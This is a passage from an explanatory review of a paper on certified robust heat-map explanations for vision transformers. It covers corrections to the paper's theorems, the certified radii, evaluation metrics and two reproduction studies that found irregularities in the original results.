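Kurek and colleagues could not verify either theorem as printed, and they published revised versions with proofs. In Theorem 4.4, they changed "at most" to "less than". This matters only at the exact boundary, where the two most likely classes can tie.

Kurek and colleagues object to a lemma about the smallest divergence, used for Theorem 5.1. Hu's team states it as a minimum over vectors that keep the required overlap, but that minimum is zero because the original vector keeps the overlap perfectly. Kurek and colleagues are right that the minimum must be taken over vectors that break the overlap. The proof of the lemma does this, so the mistake is in the statement and the resulting formula is sound.

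They replace the formula with the one from Liu's team, which looks quite different:

$$-\ln\Big(2k_0\Big(\frac{1}{2k_0}\sum_{i\in S} w_i^{1-\alpha}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}+\sum_{i\notin S} w_i\Big).$$

The Rényi divergence from $P$ to $Q$ generally differs from the divergence from $Q$ to $P$. Hu's formula uses the divergence from the original vector to the altered one, and Liu's uses the reverse. Both formulas give valid radii because the divergence between the two Gaussian distributions is the same in both directions, so one can use the larger radius. In the four-patch example, Liu's formula gives $0.1425\,\sigma$, compared with $0.1419\,\sigma$ from Hu's.

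The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters more for the class probabilities. In both teams' versions, the lemma puts the original distribution first but uses the formula for the reverse order. If the probabilities change from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.5, 0.5) and $\alpha = 2$, the divergence is 0.67 with the original first, but the lemma's formula gives 3.23. The radius is again unaffected because the Gaussian bound is symmetric.

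The revised Theorem 5.1 requires $\sigma^2$ to be at most the larger of two terms, although the proof in Kurek and colleagues' appendix needs it to be greater than both. Read literally, the requirement would be met even if no noise were added to the image. They also removed $\gamma$ from the condition because the original proof justifies that term by "utility robustness", which the original paper never defines. But the inequality under that name is the definition's second condition, that the predictions stay within $\gamma$ of each other. Without that term, the revised condition ensures that the top class stays the same, which is weaker than what the definition requires.

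Kurek and colleagues conclude that they cannot vouch for Algorithm 2. Its formulas for $\ell_2$ changes still hold after these corrections if the averages and probabilities in them are exact, but the algorithm uses only estimates of those values.

### Estimates from a limited number of copies

Randomized smoothing normally accounts for sampling error. Cohen's procedure replaces the observed share of the leading class with a cautious lower limit on its true probability, and abstains if that limit is not above one half. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) identifies the method for calculating the limit as the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard tool for counts. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives Cohen's settings as 100,000 copies per picture and a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

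Algorithm 2 makes no such allowance and puts the observed frequencies straight into the formula. If ten copies out of ten are labelled "cat", the estimated probabilities are 1 and 0, and the formula for the prediction radius returns infinity. With Cohen's error rate, the same ten copies show only that the true probability of "cat" is above 0.501, which gives a radius of $0.003\,\sigma$.

The averaged attention is also an estimate, and the ranking radius depends on small differences within it. Under Liu and colleagues' error bound, it takes more than 60,000 copies of a picture to be 99.9% confident that all 196 averages are within 0.01 of their true values. That margin is itself about twice the average weight of a patch. The bound is cautious, and maps that vary little between copies would need fewer, but the two copies per picture in Hu's demonstration code are far too few to certify anything.

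### Certifying single pixels

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid several of these difficulties by asking a simpler question. They argue that one overlap figure for a whole picture is too coarse, because it doesn't show which parts of the map are reliable and a few unstable pixels can spoil it. Their method marks each pixel as important if it is in the top $K$ percent of the map, and as unimportant otherwise. It repeats this on noisy copies of the picture and certifies a pixel if it gets the same mark in more than a share $\tau$ of them, after allowing for sampling error. It abstains on the remaining pixels.

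Every certified pixel keeps its mark within a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, the same expression as in Cohen's work. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is 0.10, or $0.67\,\sigma$. At the FViT noise level it would be 0.021, almost five times the ranking radius in the four-patch example. Certification depends only on how often a pixel is selected, and no longer on how far apart the attention values are. The drawback is that the map may have large blank areas. A radius of 0.10 is also still about 120 times too small to cover the default attack on all values.

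The method works with any way of making heat maps, so it could also certify the output of DDS. Anani and colleagues applied it to 12 heat-map methods on five classifiers, one of them a vision transformer, using 100 pictures and 100 noisy copies of each. When they raised $\tau$ to 0.95, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every method, because even 100 identical marks out of 100 establish a probability of only about 0.93 at their error rate.

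Separately from stability, the team measured whether the certified pixels mattered to the classifier. In one test they deleted the certified important pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how fast the classifier's confidence fell. In another they placed four pictures of different classes in a grid and checked whether the map for one class stayed on the right picture. RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and measures how the output changes, and LRP, which traces the output score back through the network, had the best balance of stability, location and faithfulness. The team did not run LRP on the transformer, where RISE did best.

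Results from two gradient-based methods show why the separate tests are necessary. At the final layer of ResNet-18, an older kind of network, both methods produced almost the same grid-like pattern for every picture. Nearly all the pixels in their maps were certifiable, but the maps located the right object no better than chance. Deleting the certified pixels still sharply reduced the network's confidence, which Anani and colleagues attribute to the damage that a grid of missing pixels does to any picture.

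## What the experiments and two repetition studies found

The certified radius is far smaller than the attacks Hu and colleagues used in their experiments, so evidence that DDS helps against them has to come from measurements. They tested the original ViT and two variants: DeiT, which needs less training data, and Swin, which limits attention to small windows of the picture. The pictures came from ImageNet, COCO (everyday scenes) and Cityscapes (street scenes).

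Before making each heat map, the team altered the picture with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack repeatedly shifts the colour values in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, recalculating the direction at each step. By default it took ten steps of 2/255 and kept the total change to any value within 8/255. The team then compared Transformer Attribution combined with DDS against five methods that did not use DDS: plain Transformer Attribution, LRP, GradCAM, Rollout and raw attention.

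PGD is designed to cause a wrong prediction, so it changes the heat map only as a side effect. All the attacks in the FViT paper target the prediction. The attack by Pesce and colleagues, which changed the explanation while barely changing the prediction, would test the definition's first condition more directly.

### Matching outlines

The segmentation pictures come with outlines of the objects in them. Hu's team treated these outlines as the correct answer and counted a pixel as part of an object if its heat-map value was above the map's average.

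Imagine a 100-pixel picture in which a dog covers 40 pixels and a map marks 50, 35 of them on the dog. The map correctly labels 35 dog pixels and 45 background pixels, so its pixel accuracy is 0.80. Intersection over union divides the number of pixels that the map and the outline share by the number that either covers. It is 35/55 for the dog and 45/65 for the background, which average to a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 0.66. Marking 50 pixels at random would give a pixel accuracy of about 0.50 and an mIoU of about 0.33. Mean average precision (mAP) uses the heat-map values directly, so it needs no cut-off.

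These scores are higher when a map highlights what a person would call the object. If a classifier recognises dogs by the lawn, a faithful map highlights the lawn and scores badly. A high score after an attack shows that the map still looks sensible, which is only weak evidence of what the classifier relied on.

### Erasing pixels

The other kind of test involves the classifier itself. In the "positive" version, which resembles Anani and colleagues' deletion test, the tester erases the highest-ranked 10% to 90% of the pixels, and a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. The "negative" version starts with the lowest-ranked pixels, and a larger area is better. Hu and colleagues got the best results in both versions with DDS, and in the positive version they did so at every attack strength from 0 to 32/255.

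Erasing tests come closer to measuring faithfulness, but they don't reliably distinguish advanced explanation methods from random noise. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) ran four such tests on ten explanation methods and on maps of random noise, using three transformers and three sets of pictures. The random maps did about as well as the advanced methods and sometimes beat some of them, including Transformer Attribution.

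One of their examples, a photograph of a linnet, suggests why. After they erased the top 30% of pixels as ranked by Transformer Attribution, raw attention or a random map, the classifier's confidence had dropped by more than 0.9 in all three cases. A picture with so much missing no longer resembles anything in the training data, so the classifier may fail regardless of which pixels are gone.

Their own measure, SaCo, erases one part of the picture at a time. It sorts the pixels into groups by rank, usually ten, and compares every pair of groups:

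$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)} .$$

Here $s_i$ is the total heat-map score of group $i$, with the highest-ranked group first. The sign $c_{ij}$ is $+1$ if erasing group $i$ lowers the confidence at least as much as erasing group $j$, and $-1$ otherwise. Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and erasing them lowers the confidence by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group is correctly ahead of the other two, which adds $3+5$. The second and third are in the wrong order, which subtracts 2. The result is $6/10 = 0.6$. A random map scores about zero.

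On ImageNet, Transformer Attribution had a SaCo score of 0.39, ahead of Rollout (0.25), raw attention (0.18), GradCAM (0.11) and LRP (0.01). This supports Hu and colleagues' choice of Transformer Attribution, although 0.39 is far from 1. Neither they nor Kurek and colleagues measured SaCo with DDS, so their results do not show whether DDS improves a map's score.

### The original results

For the ViT on ImageNet under the default attack, DDS raised the pixel accuracy of Transformer Attribution from 0.73 to 0.76, the mIoU from 0.62 to 0.65 and the mAP from 0.90 to 0.93. The gains on the other models and datasets were the same size, except for DeiT on COCO, which did not improve.

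The appendix results for slightly stronger attacks are much less favourable. At 9/255, one grey level more than the default, the pixel accuracy with DDS on the same task was 0.64 and the mAP was 0.73, the lowest of all six methods. DDS has the best score in only about half of the 72 combinations of attack strength, model, dataset and measure, although Hu and colleagues write that it "outperforms all other baselines" in this comparison.

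The main table also gives a classification accuracy for each explanation method. For the same undefended ViT, accuracy ranges from 0.78 with raw attention to 0.82 with Transformer Attribution. These values should be identical, because an explanation method does not alter the classifier. Kurek and colleagues left this measure out of their repetition because the paper never defines it.

Other parts of the paper give very different figures for an undefended model's accuracy under attack. It is 92.1% in the ablation, where the team removed parts of DDS to see what each contributes. In a third comparison in the appendix, the model's accuracy is 95.74% on unaltered pictures and zero under attack at 8/255. The percentages in that comparison all fit a sample of 47 pictures, so one picture changes the accuracy by about two percentage points.

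The ablation has the following results.

| Version | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation accuracy (%) | mIoU | Positive erasing (lower is better) | Negative erasing (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DDS | 99.5 | 97.8 | 0.985 | 15.29 | 63.23 |
| Without added noise | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.977 | 18.51 | 54.65 |
| Without denoiser | 96.4 | 94.7 | 0.965 | 21.36 | 50.53 |
| Without either | 92.1 | 90.5 | 0.947 | 38.13 | 48.58 |

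Both parts help by every measure, and the denoiser helps more. However, even the version without any defence reaches an mIoU of 0.947 in this ablation, while the best mIoU for ImageNet in the main table is 0.67. The classification accuracy of 99.5% under attack is also well above the 85.22% that the appendix reports for an ordinary ViT on unaltered ImageNet pictures. The ablation must use different data or a different measure, but neither the main text nor the appendix explains the difference. The team may have compared the maps with the model's own maps of the unaltered pictures, which would make high scores easier to reach.

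The denoiser mattered even more in the comparison on 47 pictures. At the default attack strength, the classifier got no pictures right with noise alone, 38 with a denoising method called DiffPure, and 39 with full DDS. At each of the other strengths, it got three more pictures right with DDS than with DiffPure.

DDS can also lower the ViT's accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, accuracy rose slightly to 86.35% with noise of 2/255, but fell to 84.83% at 5/255 and 79.59% at 10/255. The appendix has no accuracy figure for the default noise of 8/255.

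### Testing the certified radius

Hu and colleagues checked the radius $R$ from Algorithm 2 by attacking the smoothed classifier with PGD. They started from images that it classified correctly within $R$ and looked for changes that would make it fail. The attack succeeded 23% of the time at $1.5R$ and 64% of the time at $2R$. They concluded that the bound is tight, meaning that the true limit is not much larger than $R$.

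This test covers only the predicted class, although the ranking of the patches usually determines $R$. A change of class at $2R$ does not show when the patches change. The natural check would be to attack the map and measure the top-k overlap. The paper and its appendix report no top-k overlap, and Kurek and colleagues did not measure it either.

The nearest thing is a "faithfulness score" in the appendix, which is one divided by the average difference between a heat map and a "ground-truth" map. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks the score was 3.27 at 2/255, 11.90 at 4/255 and 4.74 at 8/255. The maps run from 0 to 1, so these scores correspond to average differences of 0.31, 0.08 and 0.21. Oddly, the difference was largest under the weakest attack. It is also unclear whether the "ground truth" is the outline of the object or the map of the unaltered picture. The score would measure stability only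 in the second case.

The success rates are also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. At the default noise, if 99.999% of the noisy copies fall into one class, Cohen's formula gives a radius of 0.13, and the Rényi formula gives less. Twice that radius is about 1/45 of the $\ell_2$ size that the default attack can reach. Yet the defended classifier got 39 of the 47 pictures right under that attack.

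The target of the attack may explain this. In the radius test, PGD attacked the whole pipeline, including the denoiser. In the other tests, it may have attacked only the plain transformer, with DDS cleaning the picture afterwards. Kurek and colleagues describe their own erasing test in that order, attacking the picture first and then running the model with or without DDS. An attacker who knows about the denoiser can look for changes that survive it, so the main results may overstate the protection. A higher noise level in the radius test would also fit the figures, since it would make $R$ larger, but the paper gives neither the noise level nor the size of $R$ for this test.

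### The repetition by Kurek and colleagues

Kurek and colleagues repeated the outline test on ImageNet with ViT and DeiT, using ready-made models and the default attack. They also added DDS to every explanation method, because Hu's team had described it as a plug-in that works with any of them. They included a newer method, Attribution Rollout. The table shows the mIoU for each combination next to the original figures.

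| Method | Original, ViT, attacked | ViT, no attack | ViT, attacked | ViT, attacked, with DDS | DeiT, attacked | DeiT, attacked, with DDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Rollout | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| GradCAM | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| LRP | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
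| Attribution Rollout | – | – | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The results supported the central claim. For Transformer Attribution on the ViT, the attack lowered mIoU from 0.62 to 0.52, and DDS raised it to 0.58. Pixel accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.73 and recovered to 0.77. DDS recovered more than half of each loss, a slightly larger benefit than in the original paper. On DeiT, DDS raised pixel accuracy even more, from 0.68 to 0.79.

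The evidence for the plug-in claim was weaker. On DeiT, DDS lowered the pixel accuracy of raw attention from 0.66 to 0.60 and did not improve Rollout or LRP. Kurek and colleagues suggest that DDS may help mainly with methods that use gradients. Rollout's result on the ViT does not fit this explanation, since Rollout uses no gradients but gained as much as Transformer Attribution.

The attack did not lower GradCAM's score on the ViT, but DDS still raised the mIoU from 0.42 to 0.47, above the value for unaltered pictures, so this gain can't come from repairing the attack's damage. Perhaps combining the maps of several noisy copies produces broader, smoother shapes that fit an outline better. Running DDS on unaltered pictures would show how much of the improvement in the other rows has the same cause, but the repetition does not include those results.

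The team used a random sample of 4,000 ImageNet pictures for the erasing tests. The methods ranked in the same order as in the original, although attack strength mattered less. Attribution Rollout with DDS did best. The team also reran the heat-map demonstration that one of the original authors put online and got nearly identical maps.

### Differences from the original scores

Several methods scored much lower in the repetition than in the original. GradCAM's mIoU was 0.42 instead of 0.58, and its mAP was 0.72 instead of 0.86. The original figures are even higher than the 0.41 and 0.72 that the paper introducing Transformer Attribution reported for GradCAM without any attack. Kurek and colleagues could not explain this.

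Small choices in the code can change the results considerably. On unaltered pictures, LRP had a pixel accuracy of 51% with its earlier published implementation and 66% with the one in Hu and colleagues' demonstration, because the two handle one step of the calculation differently. That gap is several times larger than the usual effect of DDS. Hu's team also describes taking raw attention from the first layer, while Kurek's team describes taking it from the last.

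Kurek and colleagues also point out a regular pattern in the original main table. From raw attention to Rollout, GradCAM, LRP and Transformer Attribution, every score rises by exactly 0.02 at each step, or by 0.01 for classification accuracy. DDS then adds 0.03. Every DeiT score is 0.01 above the matching ViT score, and every Swin score is 0.02 above it. Of the table's 144 cells, 142 follow this pattern, and the two exceptions are the DDS results for DeiT on COCO. The pattern does not appear in the repetition's results or in the original results for attacks of 9/255 and 10/255.

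They did not have the code behind the table. The public demonstration contained only a notebook for drawing heat maps, in which the noise level varied from one part to another, so they had to guess many settings. They left out COCO and Cityscapes because they lacked the trained models and a description of the procedure.

Kurek and colleagues wrote to the original authors at the end of January 2025 and were told that the public code was outdated and that the version used for the paper would soon be published. They asked again in April and had received neither the code nor an answer when they finished their study. They suggest that the newer code may have improved all the methods, which would explain the higher original scores. They do not explain the even steps.

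### The repetition by Changlani and colleagues

Changlani and colleagues repeated the study separately and published their results in the same journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, with a Reproducibility Certification. They report "certain challenges" in reproducing the results, but conclude that the main claims hold. They also tested other denoisers and tried to extend the gain in robustness beyond the original setting. Their findings agree with those of Kurek and colleagues on the direction of the effect, but the size of the original scores remains unexplained.
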